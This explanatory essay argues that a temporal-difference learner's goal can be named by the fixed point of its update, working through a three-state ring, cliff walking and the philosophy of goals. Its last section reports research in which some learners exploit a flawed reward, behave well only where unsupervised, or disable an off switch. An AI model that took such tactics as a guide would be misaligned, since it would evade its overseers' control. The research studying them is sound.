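# Ascribing goals to reinforcement learners by their fixed points instead of by an objective function

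## How temporal-difference learning works and why it has no loss to name its goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Many of its methods are forms of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. A TD learner keeps an estimate of the reward still to come. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus its estimate for the situation it has reached, so it learns partly from its own guesses. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) describes TD as the most widely used method for learning such estimates and one of the oldest.

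For most learning programs, we can identify the goal from the loss, a function that measures how badly the program is doing. The designer chooses the loss, and the program adjusts its parameters in the direction that lowers it fastest. For example, a program that fits a line to data by least squares has the goal of making the squared error small, in the thin sense of "goal" that suits such a program. We can't identify the goal of TD learning this way, because its update is not, in general, the direction of steepest descent for any function.

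If a TD learner's update minimises no loss, one option is to identify the learner's goal by the update's fixed point, the estimate that the update leaves unchanged on average. No established school defends this approach under a distinct name. It draws on reinforcement-learning theory, the philosophy of goals, and writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

### Values and the equations they satisfy

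The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. The chances of each reward and next state depend only on s and a, not on anything earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count: each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

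V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes when the learner follows the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is defined the same way, except that the learner takes action a first and then follows the policy.

A process with three states can illustrate most of what matters. It moves from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, forever. Leaving state 3 gives a reward of 1, the other two moves give no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For now, the learner makes no choices and only has to predict.

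Nobody needs to add up an infinite series to find the values. Everything that follows the first reward is itself a discounted sum of rewards, starting from the next state, so the value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

For the ring, this means V₁ = 0.9V₂, V₂ = 0.9V₃ and V₃ = 1 + 0.9V₁. Substituting the first two into the third gives V₃ = 1 + 0.729V₃, so V₃ is 1/0.271, or about 3.69. Then V₂ is about 3.32 and V₁ about 2.99. State 3 has the highest value because the reward comes soonest from there.

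The right-hand side of the Bellman equation also gives a procedure for updating any set of value estimates. The procedure, called the Bellman operator T, replaces each estimate with the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. The true values V are the estimates that T leaves unchanged, so V = TV. If rewards are bounded, there is exactly one such V. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) builds its account of TD on this standard result.

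T has only one fixed point because it is a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. If two sets differ by at most 1 in any state, then after one application of T they differ by at most 0.9, because T multiplies every estimate it uses by γ. There can't be two different fixed points, because T would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. Applying T repeatedly also converges to the fixed point from any starting estimates. If every estimate in the ring starts at zero, the largest error is 3.69. One application gives the estimates (0, 0, 1), with a largest error of 3.32, and a second gives (0, 0.9, 1), with a largest error of 2.99. After 44 applications, less than one per cent of the original error remains.

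Choices call for a second equation. Suppose state 1 now has two actions: "go", which moves on to state 2 as before, and "wait", which pays 0.2 and stays in state 1. The best achievable action values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

The only change is the maximum, which values each action as if the learner will take the best action available next. In the ring, going is worth 2.99, as before. Waiting once and then going is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.99, or about 2.89, so the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state, goes. The operator behind this equation is also a contraction with factor γ, so Q* is the equation's only solution.

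### The three updates

Solving these equations directly requires the transition probabilities and the expected rewards. A TD learner has neither. It has a table of estimates and a stream of experience, and it corrects the table one entry at a time. The simplest version, TD(0), estimates the values of the states under whatever policy is running:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the new target, r + γV(s′), and the old estimate. The step size α, a small positive number, sets how much of that difference each update removes.

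In the ring, with α at 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero, the first lap changes only V₃, which rises to 0.5 when the reward arrives. On the second lap, V₂ rises to 0.225 because V₃ is now above zero, and V₃ rises to 0.75. V₁ first changes on the third lap, when it rises to about 0.10. The reward's influence moves back one state per lap and reaches earlier states only through the learner's own estimates.

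To choose actions a learner needs action values. Sarsa, which takes its name from the five items in its update (state, action, reward, next state, next action), applies the same correction to a table of Q:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the learner really takes next. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, puts the best-looking next action in its place:

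Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa and Q-learning differ once the learner explores. A common way to explore is the epsilon-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability epsilon and the greedy action otherwise. Suppose such a learner leaves state 3, arrives in state 1 and happens to pick "wait" at random. Sarsa corrects its estimate for state 3 using the value of waiting. Q-learning uses the higher value of going, even though the learner did not go. Sarsa is therefore called on-policy, because it learns about the policy that generates its data, and Q-learning is called off-policy, because it learns about a different one. The original ring has only one action per state, so the TD(0), Sarsa and Q-learning updates are the same, and whatever the ring shows about TD(0) also holds there for the other two.

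### Testing the update for a loss

The TD(0) update is a semi-gradient, because it differentiates the prediction V(s) but treats the target r + γV(s′) as a constant. With the target held constant, the TD(0) step is exactly a gradient descent step on half the squared TD error, ½[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]². But V(s′) is also an entry in the learner's table, and true gradient descent would change it along with V(s), moving the target toward the prediction, while TD(0) leaves it unchanged.

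That alone does not settle the matter, since the step might still be the gradient of some other, less obvious function. There is a test for this. Average the update over the states in proportion to how often the learner visits them, a third of the time each in the ring. The average change, per unit of step size, is b − AV, where b is the vector (0, 0, 1/3) and

A = D(I − 0.9P)

P is the table of transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and D has the visiting frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Written out, A is

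```
 0.333   −0.300    0
 0        0.333   −0.300
−0.300    0        0.333
```

Suppose that b − AV were the downhill direction of some function F. Then A would hold the second derivatives of F. The entries in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1 would both come from differentiating F with respect to V₁ and V₂, but in opposite orders. The order makes no difference for a smooth function, so the two entries would be equal. They are −0.3 and 0, so no such F exists.

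The asymmetry arises because state 2 comes after state 1, so the estimate for state 1 depends on the estimate for state 2, but not the reverse. We can also see it by moving the estimates around a closed loop. Suppose we raise V₁ from 0 to 1, then V₂ from 0 to 1, then return V₁ to 0 and finally V₂ to 0, adding up the update's component along the path as we go. If the update were the gradient of a function, the total would be zero. Instead, it is −0.3, and every further lap adds another −0.3.

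Bhandari and colleagues give this test in a footnote, for the more general case where a weighted sum of features replaces the table, and report that the matrix is "typically" not symmetric. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, write that symmetry fails "in some cases". These qualifiers are needed because the matrix is sometimes symmetric. If the process in the ring moved to each neighbour with probability one half, every off-diagonal entry of A would be −0.15 and the matrix would be symmetric, so the average update would be true gradient descent on a quadratic function. The same symmetry holds for any reversible process, one that in the long run moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s.

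Karmakar (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, applies the test to a single transition instead of the average. The test then fails even for a reversible process, because a move from state 1 to state 2 adjusts V₁ using V₂ but leaves V₂ unchanged, and only averaging restores the symmetry. So TD as a general method does not follow the gradient of any function, but its average step does on some processes. These exceptions do little to help name the learner's goal. If a method works on a two-way ring but fails on a one-way ring, for the same learner with the same update, it depends on how the process moves between states and not on the learner.

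The average update of the learner on the one-way ring still leads to the correct values from any starting point, provided the step size is small. The error has two parts, the mean error across the three states and the differences between the states' errors. The mean shrinks slowly and without rotating; with a step size of 0.1, it halves about every 208 steps. The differences shrink about fourteen times as fast and rotate as they shrink, so the path is a spiral. By the time they have made a quarter turn, only about 5 per cent of them is left.

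Though small, the rotation shows that temporal-difference learning is not descending a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, even if each state has its own step size or the estimates are measured on another fixed scale. Even with these changes, gradient descent can curve on its way to the minimum, but it cannot spiral around it.

Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, agree that the TD step is not the gradient of any objective. But they also observe that if we freeze a copy of the current estimates and compute the targets from it, the squared distance to those targets is a loss, and the TD step descends it. Deep Q-learning, the version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, keeps such a copy fixed for many steps at a time. So perhaps TD does have a loss, but a new one at every step.

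In the ring, the minimum of the loss moves whenever the frozen copy changes. With the copy at (0, 0, 0), the loss is lowest at (0, 0, 1). With the copy at (0, 0, 1), it is lowest at (0, 0.9, 1). Each loss has a minimum value of zero, and the learner abandons each minimum before reaching it, so these minima don't work as a list of its goals. One minimum stands out because it coincides with the frozen copy that produced it. A frozen loss is always lowest at TV, where V is the frozen copy, so V minimises the loss it sets up only when V = TV. This is the Bellman equation, and its single solution is the only point at which the losses stop changing.

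### Naming the goal by the loss or by the fixed point

The first way of naming goals, loss-based ascription, says that a learner's goal is to minimise the function that its update descends. Anyone can read this function off the algorithm, and it ranks every state of the learner, including those far from the best. On the one-way ring, the rule does not give TD a goal, because endlessly many functions have their minimum in the right place and the update does not pick one out. Liu and Olshevsky construct a quadratic that TD's average step does reduce, but they need the fixed point to write it down. Gradient-based versions of TD, beginning with the one in *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, do have a loss of their own, but they are different algorithms.

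A Monte Carlo learner on the same ring waits until it has seen enough rewards to compute the discounted sum from each state to any desired accuracy, then moves its estimate towards that sum. Because this target, unlike TD(0)'s, does not depend on the learner's own estimates, the update is true descent on the mean squared error of its predictions. The learner settles on 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69, the same values as TD(0). Loss-based ascription therefore gives the Monte Carlo learner the goal of accurate prediction and gives the TD learner no goal, although both learn from the same experience and end up with the same table. This is hard to accept, because the difference between them lies in how they reach the answer, and that should not determine whether a learner has a goal.

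Fixed-point ascription treats the two alike, naming a learner's goal by the estimates at which the expected update is zero. For TD(0) on the ring, those estimates solve V = TV, so the goal is to hold estimates that agree with one another and with the rewards, as the Bellman equation requires. This method needs no loss function or ranking of the estimates along the way, only an equation that can be written down from the update. The reward and the discount factor appear explicitly in that equation, so anyone can compute how changing either one changes the goal. The drawback is that a fixed point is only a place where change stops, and many systems stop changing without having pursued a goal.

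### The algorithm's goal and the policy's goal

There are two separate questions to ask about a reinforcement learner's goal. The first is where the learning algorithm, the rule that keeps changing the table, leads whatever the starting point. The second is what, if anything, the choices of the trained policy aim at, where the policy is the way of acting that the finished table produces. Textbooks often combine the two questions when they say that the agent learns to maximise its reward. A fixed point is a feature of the update rule, so it bears directly on the first question, but applying it to the second requires a further argument.

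The ring with a waiting action shows how the answers can differ. Suppose Q-learning runs until its table is nearly exact. Going is worth 2.99 and waiting 2.89, so the greedy policy goes. Suppose we then copy the table into a second machine that acts greedily but no longer learns, and raise the reward for waiting from 0.2 to 1 for both machines. Waiting forever is now worth 10. The original machine is still learning, so if it sometimes tries waiting, it will revise its table towards the solution of the new equation and end up waiting. The copy will keep circling and receive one unit of reward every three steps, although waiting would give it one unit every step.

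Before the reward changed, the two machines made the same greedy choices, and an observer could have described both as maximising reward. Only the learning machine updates in response to reward. The copy uses a table of numbers shaped by past rewards, and its circling fits "collect the most reward" no better than "keep moving" or "get back to state 3". A learner trained by descent on a loss would raise the same difficulty, since a program can result from minimising a function without using that function to choose its actions.

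## When a resting point may be called a goal

A fixed point must meet some further condition to count as a goal. A stone that rolls into a ditch stops there, but that is no reason to say that reaching the ditch was its goal. Engineers and philosophers have looked for such a condition since the 1940s, when they began trying to explain goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines without supposing that a future state causes present movements.

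### Goals as states of return

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal in this sense, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the difference between the present state and the goal.

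*Goal-directed systems and the good* describes two signs of a goal that the philosopher Ernest Nagel thought an observer could check from outside. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to push it off course. The standard example is the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90 per cent water. After the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it, until the level is back near 90 per cent.

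Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay on the foundations of AI alignment, uses the same idea to define optimisation. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, and it keeps doing so despite disturbances. A stable fixed point is a target set with one member. A billiard table does not qualify, because nudging one moving ball changes where the balls come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because the molecules stay in the set of positions where they began.

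The definition does not mention an objective function. Flint's example of a program that finds the square root of 2 does descend one, but it is an optimising system because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. The Babylonian method behaves the same way without computing any objective. It replaces an estimate x with the average of x and 2/x, so an estimate of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. We can find where it is heading by solving for the positive number that this step leaves unchanged.

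### The marble in the bowl

The classic objection is that a marble in a bowl also returns to rest. It is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it rolls back if we push it away. Nagel took this objection seriously, writing that if almost every process that settles were goal-directed, the concept would distinguish nothing.

One reply is that the marble doesn't supply its own energy, which Rosenblueth and colleagues require of purposeful behaviour. But this seems irrelevant, since adding a small motor to help the marble downhill would not give it a goal.

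Nagel's reply concerned how the disturbing and restoring forces come to balance. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the arrangement of the parts, and not a law of nature alone, links speed to spread. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble, because nothing brings it back if we shatter the bowl. He then uses increasingly elaborate pendulums, including one with a steel bob above a magnet, as counterexamples to a series of stricter conditions, and concludes that goal-directed systems are not just complicated equilibrium systems. In his view, the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour does no good to anything. The same marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system when a person uses them to measure how stable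 a surface is.

Flint, unlike the others, accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one. On this view, a ball with a robot that lifts it over barriers is a stronger optimising system because it withstands more kinds of disturbance. Although Nagel sought a definition of goal-directedness, Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes him observing that people before Newton regarded falling bodies as goal-directed, and leaving open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, suggests that unless the processes we call goal-directed share an inner representation of the goal, they may have nothing in common except that they remind us of people pursuing aims.

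We can judge the proposal about learners without settling whether the marble has a goal, by finding what is true of a learner and its fixed point but not of the marble and the bottom of the bowl.

### Goals that are never attained

A second objection is that a system can have a goal and never reach it. In Okasha's example, a salmon may swim towards its native stream after the stream has dried up. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, corrects too strongly, and swings more and more widely until it misses. If a system's goal were wherever it ends up, neither the salmon nor the machine would have the goal we want to ascribe to it.

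We can identify a system's goal as the state that its corrections refer to, even if the system never reaches that state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a similar point from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, that trying to maximise a quantity does not mean that the quantity is ever maximised. Fixed points suit this way of identifying goals because we can write down the equation for a fixed point even if the learner never reaches it. But some TD learners move away from their fixed point when they approximate their values, and then the equation describes a state that the learner does not seek. An equation with no solution also fails to specify a goal, because it doesn't describe any state for the learner to seek, whereas a salmon can still seek a stream that has dried up.

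Abel and colleagues also criticise treating learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution. They prefer to treat it as continual adaptation. If rewards keep changing, there is no final table of values, but at each moment there is still an equation and a point that solves it. The learner follows that point as it moves, as the torpedo follows its target.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for whether a learner's fixed point may be called its goal:

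1. Specification: we can work out the fixed point without running the learner.
2. Return: the learner goes back to the fixed point after a disturbance.
3. Retargeting: when the reward changes, the fixed point moves and the learner follows.
4. Error: the fixed point gives a standard by which the learner's present state is in error.

The specification test allows a goal to go unattained and keeps us from inferring the goal from the outcome. The return test combines Nagel's persistence with Flint's basin of attraction, and the error test comes from the 1943 paper. Retargeting is Flint's term. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, but generally no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

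Psychologists use a test similar to the retargeting test but stricter. As Okasha describes it, Anthony Dickinson considers a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and has then been conditioned to find the food unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, Dickinson calls the pressing a habit, not a goal-directed action. A Q-learner's pressing would also look like a habit, because the Q-learner lowers its value for pressing only after it presses again and receives the poorer reward. It can still pass the retargeting test, which concerns where learning eventually leads, so passing is evidence about the algorithm's goal rather than the trained policy's.

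### Whether the ascription is trivial

Every process that converges gets closer to its own limit, at least in the long run. If a cup of coffee cools to 20 degrees, we can say that it was minimising its distance from 20 degrees. *Defining optimization*, a page by the agent-foundations group Dovetail, describes an even more general version, in which someone takes whatever a system did and calls that exact outcome its target. The claim that a TD learner seeks its fixed point may be true only in the sense that every process that converges seeks its limit.

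The specification test requires us to specify the resting point before we see where the learner settles. For the three-state ring, anyone who knows the transitions, the rewards and the discount factor can calculate the resting point (2.99, 3.32 and 3.69) before the learner takes a step, and if the learner settled elsewhere, the ascription would be wrong. The equation that specifies the resting point must also have few solutions. The equation for the billiard table, "no ball is moving", predicts very little because almost any arrangement of the balls satisfies it.

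The retargeting test extends the prediction to rewards the learner has not yet encountered. In the ring with a waiting action, let w be the reward for waiting. While w is below about 0.30, going is better, and raising w changes only the value of waiting, which is w + 2.69. Above that level, waiting forever is best and is worth 10w, and raising w raises every other value too. At w = 1, waiting is worth 10, going is worth 8.1, and states 2 and 3 are worth 9 and 10. A single equation gives the resting point for every w, whereas a goal inferred from one finished run could not be used to predict what happens after w changes.

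The ascription therefore has some content, but the coffee also passes the tests of specification and retargeting, because its resting point is the temperature of the room and moves when the room warms up. The coffee's resting point depends only on its surroundings, while a Q-learner's value for going depends on a reward two moves further on and on which actions are available along the way. The Q-learner's resting point thus depends on more, but this is a difference in degree, and the two tests alone can't make it a difference in kind.

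### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from prediction instead of equilibrium. He describes the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the most predictive interpretation of this kind assigns to it. Adopting the stance is optional, but how well it predicts the system's behavior is an objective fact.

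Dennett faces a triviality problem too, since a lectern behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is. He replies that the intentional stance gives us no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and ascribed a desire to match. The specification test relies on the same reasoning.

The problem is hard for an approach based on behaviour alone. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal in some imagined environment. Their proof uses an environment in which any departure from the actual behaviour destroys all chance of success. They regard this reading as unhelpful, but their framework cannot yet rank it below a better one.

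Two other proposals require more than a fit with behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its holding beliefs and acting optimally on them. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would accept a goal when it unifies behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers, such as the many ways in which an animal seeks food. Tabular Q-learning does badly by Bennett's standard, because one short update rule and a rule for choosing actions explain everything it does.

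Like Biehl and Virgo's approach, fixed-point ascription depends on the system's internal workings, so its results can differ from those of Dennett's intentional stance. Until the rewards change, the intentional stance works equally well on a settled Q-learner and on a frozen copy of its table, but only the Q-learner has an update, and therefore a fixed point that could be called a goal. However, the intentional stance can be applied to a system whose workings nobody knows, and it can be used to predict the next action, whereas a fixed point can be used to predict only where the learning will end.

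### The marble and the Q-learner

The marble passes the specification test, because we can work out the lowest point from the shape of the bowl. It passes the return test as long as we don't push it over the rim. It is less clear whether the marble can be retargeted. There is no reward to change, but we can tilt the bowl, and the resting point will move. However, the slope of the bowl is also what moves the marble, so tilting it alters the mechanism along with the target. In Q-learning we alter one incoming number and leave the update rule alone. This difference is real, but it isn't a strong reason to ascribe a goal to the learner and not to the marble. A steel marble on a flat table, with a switch that selects one of several magnets underneath, would be easy to retarget, but saying that it had a goal would be no more plausible than saying so of the marble in the bowl.

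If we glue the marble halfway up the side, it is higher than it would otherwise be but not wrong about anything, so it fails the error test.

Tabular Q-learning passes the specification test because the Bellman optimality equation defines Q* without reference to a learner. It passes the return test only if it keeps exploring. Suppose the learner on the ring has settled, with the reward for waiting at 0.2, and we overwrite its value for going, 2.99, with 0. A purely greedy learner now waits and never tries going again, so its value for waiting falls from 2.89 to 2 and stays there. An epsilon-greedy learner eventually goes by chance. Its target for that move is 2.99, so with a step size of 0.5 the overwritten value rises to about 1.5, and later visits correct the rest of the table. The same exploration lets it pass the retargeting test when the reward for waiting rises to 1.

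It also passes the error test. If we overwrite the entry with 0 and then stop all learning, the table remains wrong, because going would still bring 2.99 in discounted reward, which anyone can check by sending the machine round the ring. We can also detect an error without knowing Q*. If one application of the Bellman operator changes no entry by more than 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no entry can be more than 10 away from its value in Q*, because the largest error is at most 1 plus 0.9 times itself. For a table of zeros, the largest change is exactly 1 and the largest error is 3.69.

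The policy uses the entries as estimates when it chooses the action with the larger number, which counts against the objection that they are estimates only because the designers read them that way. With the damaged table, the policy waits forever and collects 2 instead of 2.99. That loss matters to whoever wanted the reward collected, so the Q-learner is close to Bedau's marble when someone uses the marble as a measuring instrument.

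The tests are still permissive. A thermometer passes them if we substitute room temperature for reward, because we can predict where its reading will settle, the reading recovers from disturbances and follows changes in temperature, and it can be wrong. A TD(0) learner that only predicts is much like a thermometer, and in both cases the tests support ascribing the goal of an accurate reading. For Q-learning, they support ascribing the goal of holding action values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. Whether the resulting policy is a reward maximiser is a separate and disputed question.

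## Writing the fixed-point equation and reading what it asks for

Two TD learners can receive the same rewards in the same environment and have different fixed points. The reward is one term in the fixed-point equation, and the other term depends on which next action the update uses. Because the reward alone doesn't determine the equation, we have to derive it from the update before we can describe a learner's goal by its fixed point.

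### Forecasts and action rules

TD(0), which only predicts, has its fixed point on the three-state ring at 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. If the reward for leaving state 3 changes from 1 to −1, the fixed point becomes −2.99, −3.32 and −3.69, and the learner approaches it in the same way. The equation doesn't favour the first fixed point over the second, because each is a correct forecast, whether of gains or of losses.

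We revise a belief to fit the world, but we act on a goal to make the world fit it. TD(0) only revises its value estimates, so its fixed point is closer to a belief than to a goal, although it passes the four tests as well as a thermometer's reading does.

This changes when we add a rule for choosing actions. Suppose two learners use the same Sarsa update on the ring with a waiting action that pays 0.2. One usually takes the action with the highest value, the other usually takes the action with the lowest, and both explore less and less without ever stopping entirely. The first learner's values settle at 2.99 for going and 2.89 for waiting, so it keeps circling. The second's settle at 2.27 for going and 2 for waiting, so it waits forever. The first ends up with the most discounted reward available from state 1 and the second with the least, even though each learner's table contains the correct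 values for the discounted reward that follows each action under its own policy.

A single equation covers both of these learners and Q-learning too:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Σₐ′ ρ(a′ | s′, Q) Q(s′, a′)]

Here ρ is a rule that turns a table of action values into probabilities for the next action. In Q-learning, ρ puts all the probability on the action with the highest value, which gives the Bellman optimality equation. In Sarsa, ρ is the rule the learner actually uses to choose its actions. Writing a learner's equation is mostly a matter of finding the right ρ.

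### Exploration in the equation

Q-learning's equation contains nothing about how the learner explores, so its solution is Q* at any rate of exploration. Sarsa's equation does include exploration. If the learner takes a random action with a constant probability ε, the equation is

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ((1 − ε) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + ε meanₐ′ Q(s′, a′))]

On the ring with ε at 0.1, this reduces the value of going by 0.01, to 2.98, and the value of waiting by 0.02, to 2.87, so going is still the better choice. In other environments, exploration changes which action is best. John (1994) made this point early on, in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give an example with three states, in which moving right from one state risks a serious mistake at the next. Without exploration,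 moving right is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9. If half of the learner's actions are exploratory, moving right is worth 58.6 and moving left 58.8.

Cliff walking, a standard textbook task, shows the effect on a whole route. The learner crosses a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A cliff fills the ten squares between them. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1.

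Q-learning learns the shortest route, 13 steps along the edge of the cliff. But a tenth of its moves are random, and a quarter of those go down, so each step above the cliff has a 1 in 40 chance of ending in a fall. Over ten such steps the chance is about 22 per cent, so falls reduce the learner's reward by more than 20 per crossing on average. A route one row higher is only two steps longer, and a fall from it takes two random moves down. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training than Q-learning does.

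Which learner is the reward maximiser depends on whether exploration continues after training. If exploration stops, the Q-learner completes the task with a total penalty of 13, less than Sarsa incurs by taking its detour. If it continues, Sarsa does better. "It maximises reward" describes both learners loosely, but the two equations let us predict that they will take different routes and explain why.

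Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa's solution is the best policy that still explores. They consider learners that rank the actions in each state by value and take each rank with a probability fixed by the designer, so the learner controls only the ranking. Epsilon-greedy is a special case. The proof constructs a second decision process in which each action is a whole ranking. The best ranking gives the largest probability to the action with the highest value, the next largest to the next, and so on, which is how the learner already ranks them. The proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with constant exploration, since the learner goes on exploring but eventually learns nothing from it.

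A second description fits Sarsa's fixed point equally well. In an environment that replaces the learner's action with a random one a tenth of the time, the best policy is the same as the best exploring policy in the original environment. We can say that Sarsa seeks the best way to act while exploring, or that it seeks the best way to act when its actions are sometimes replaced at random. The distinction disappears if exploration fades to zero slowly enough for the learner to keep trying everything. Sarsa then converges to Q*, as Singh and colleagues also prove.

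### Actions that something else alters

In the slippery version of the task, chance interferes with the learner's actions. A damaged motor can interfere too, as can a supervisor who blocks dangerous moves. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds one element to the ordinary decision process, the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so a supervisor may block an action in one state because of what the learner would do in another. The learner observes the action the environment executed and updates the entry for that action.

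Langlois and Everitt compare four learners. The first is an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and moves towards those that earn more in total. It uses no Bellman equation, and its objective is the expected reward under whatever alterations occur. A policy maximizes this objective exactly when it is optimal in the altered environment.

Q-learning's equation, by contrast, does not contain the alteration. Each entry covers what happens after the environment executes an action, and taking the maximum assumes that the learner is free to take the best next action. The solution is therefore the Q* of the environment without the supervisor, even though the supervisor is present throughout training. Langlois and Everitt prove this in two lines and call it one of their more significant results.

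Sarsa can be extended to this setting in two ways, because "the action that the learner takes next" has become ambiguous. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the learner's own policy, whether or not the environment would execute it. If exploration fades out, its solution is the same as Q-learning's. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment executes next. For any fixed policy, its values are that policy's true values under the alterations. But it picks the action with the highest value as though that action will be executed, so it accounts for interference with later actions but not with the current one.

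Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions if the learner experiences every action in every state infinitely often. Epsilon-greedy exploration can't guarantee this, because a supervisor may block the exploratory actions. Empirical Sarsa's equation may have no solution, or it may have several if the supervisor favours whichever option the policy is most likely to choose. Their theorem that Empirical Sarsa converges to a unique solution whenever one exists is therefore too strong.

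They tested the four learners on a task with a flawed reward. The learner first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the option it did not choose. In simulation, completing the job earns a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, completing the job earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Aborting gives a reward of −3. Whenever the learner enters reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation and, if so, makes it abort. Each learner reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column of the table follows from the rewards if we ignore discounting.

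| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa try to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor stops them every time. Empirical Sarsa chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes, although choosing reality and always completing the job would earn 1.8. Only the evolution strategy finds the policy with the most reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until its overseers trust it. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably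 preferable, despite their poor scores, because these learners make the flaw in the reward obvious.

The Q-learner's table values choosing reality at 2.8, which is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, while the learner receives −2.6 on average. This gap never closes because, when the supervisor makes the learner abort, the update assigns the loss of 3 to the entry for aborting and leaves the entry for exploiting at 3. The table satisfies its own equation, but its values are correct for an environment with no supervisor, and we have to mention that environment when we state the learner's goal.

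The learners also differ in whether they work to avoid alterations. Langlois and Everitt describe two ways a learner can do this. It can steer towards states where alterations are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can adjust its policy so as not to trigger them. The evolution strategy has an incentive to do both, Empirical Sarsa only to steer, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa to do neither.

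Two grid tasks, simplified from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues, show that this indifference has a drawback. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner from moving unless the learner first disables its off switch. In the other, the learner can drink whisky on the way to its goal, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch enabled and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The evidence for Virtual Sarsa on the off-switch task is weaker, because its behavior in individual runs went back and forth between disabling the switch and leaving it enabled.

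Leike and colleagues had suggested that off-policy learners ignore such interference and on-policy learners adapt to it. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but has the same solution as Q-learning. The fixed-point equation is therefore a better guide to how a learner responds to interference than whether the learner is classed as on-policy or off-policy.

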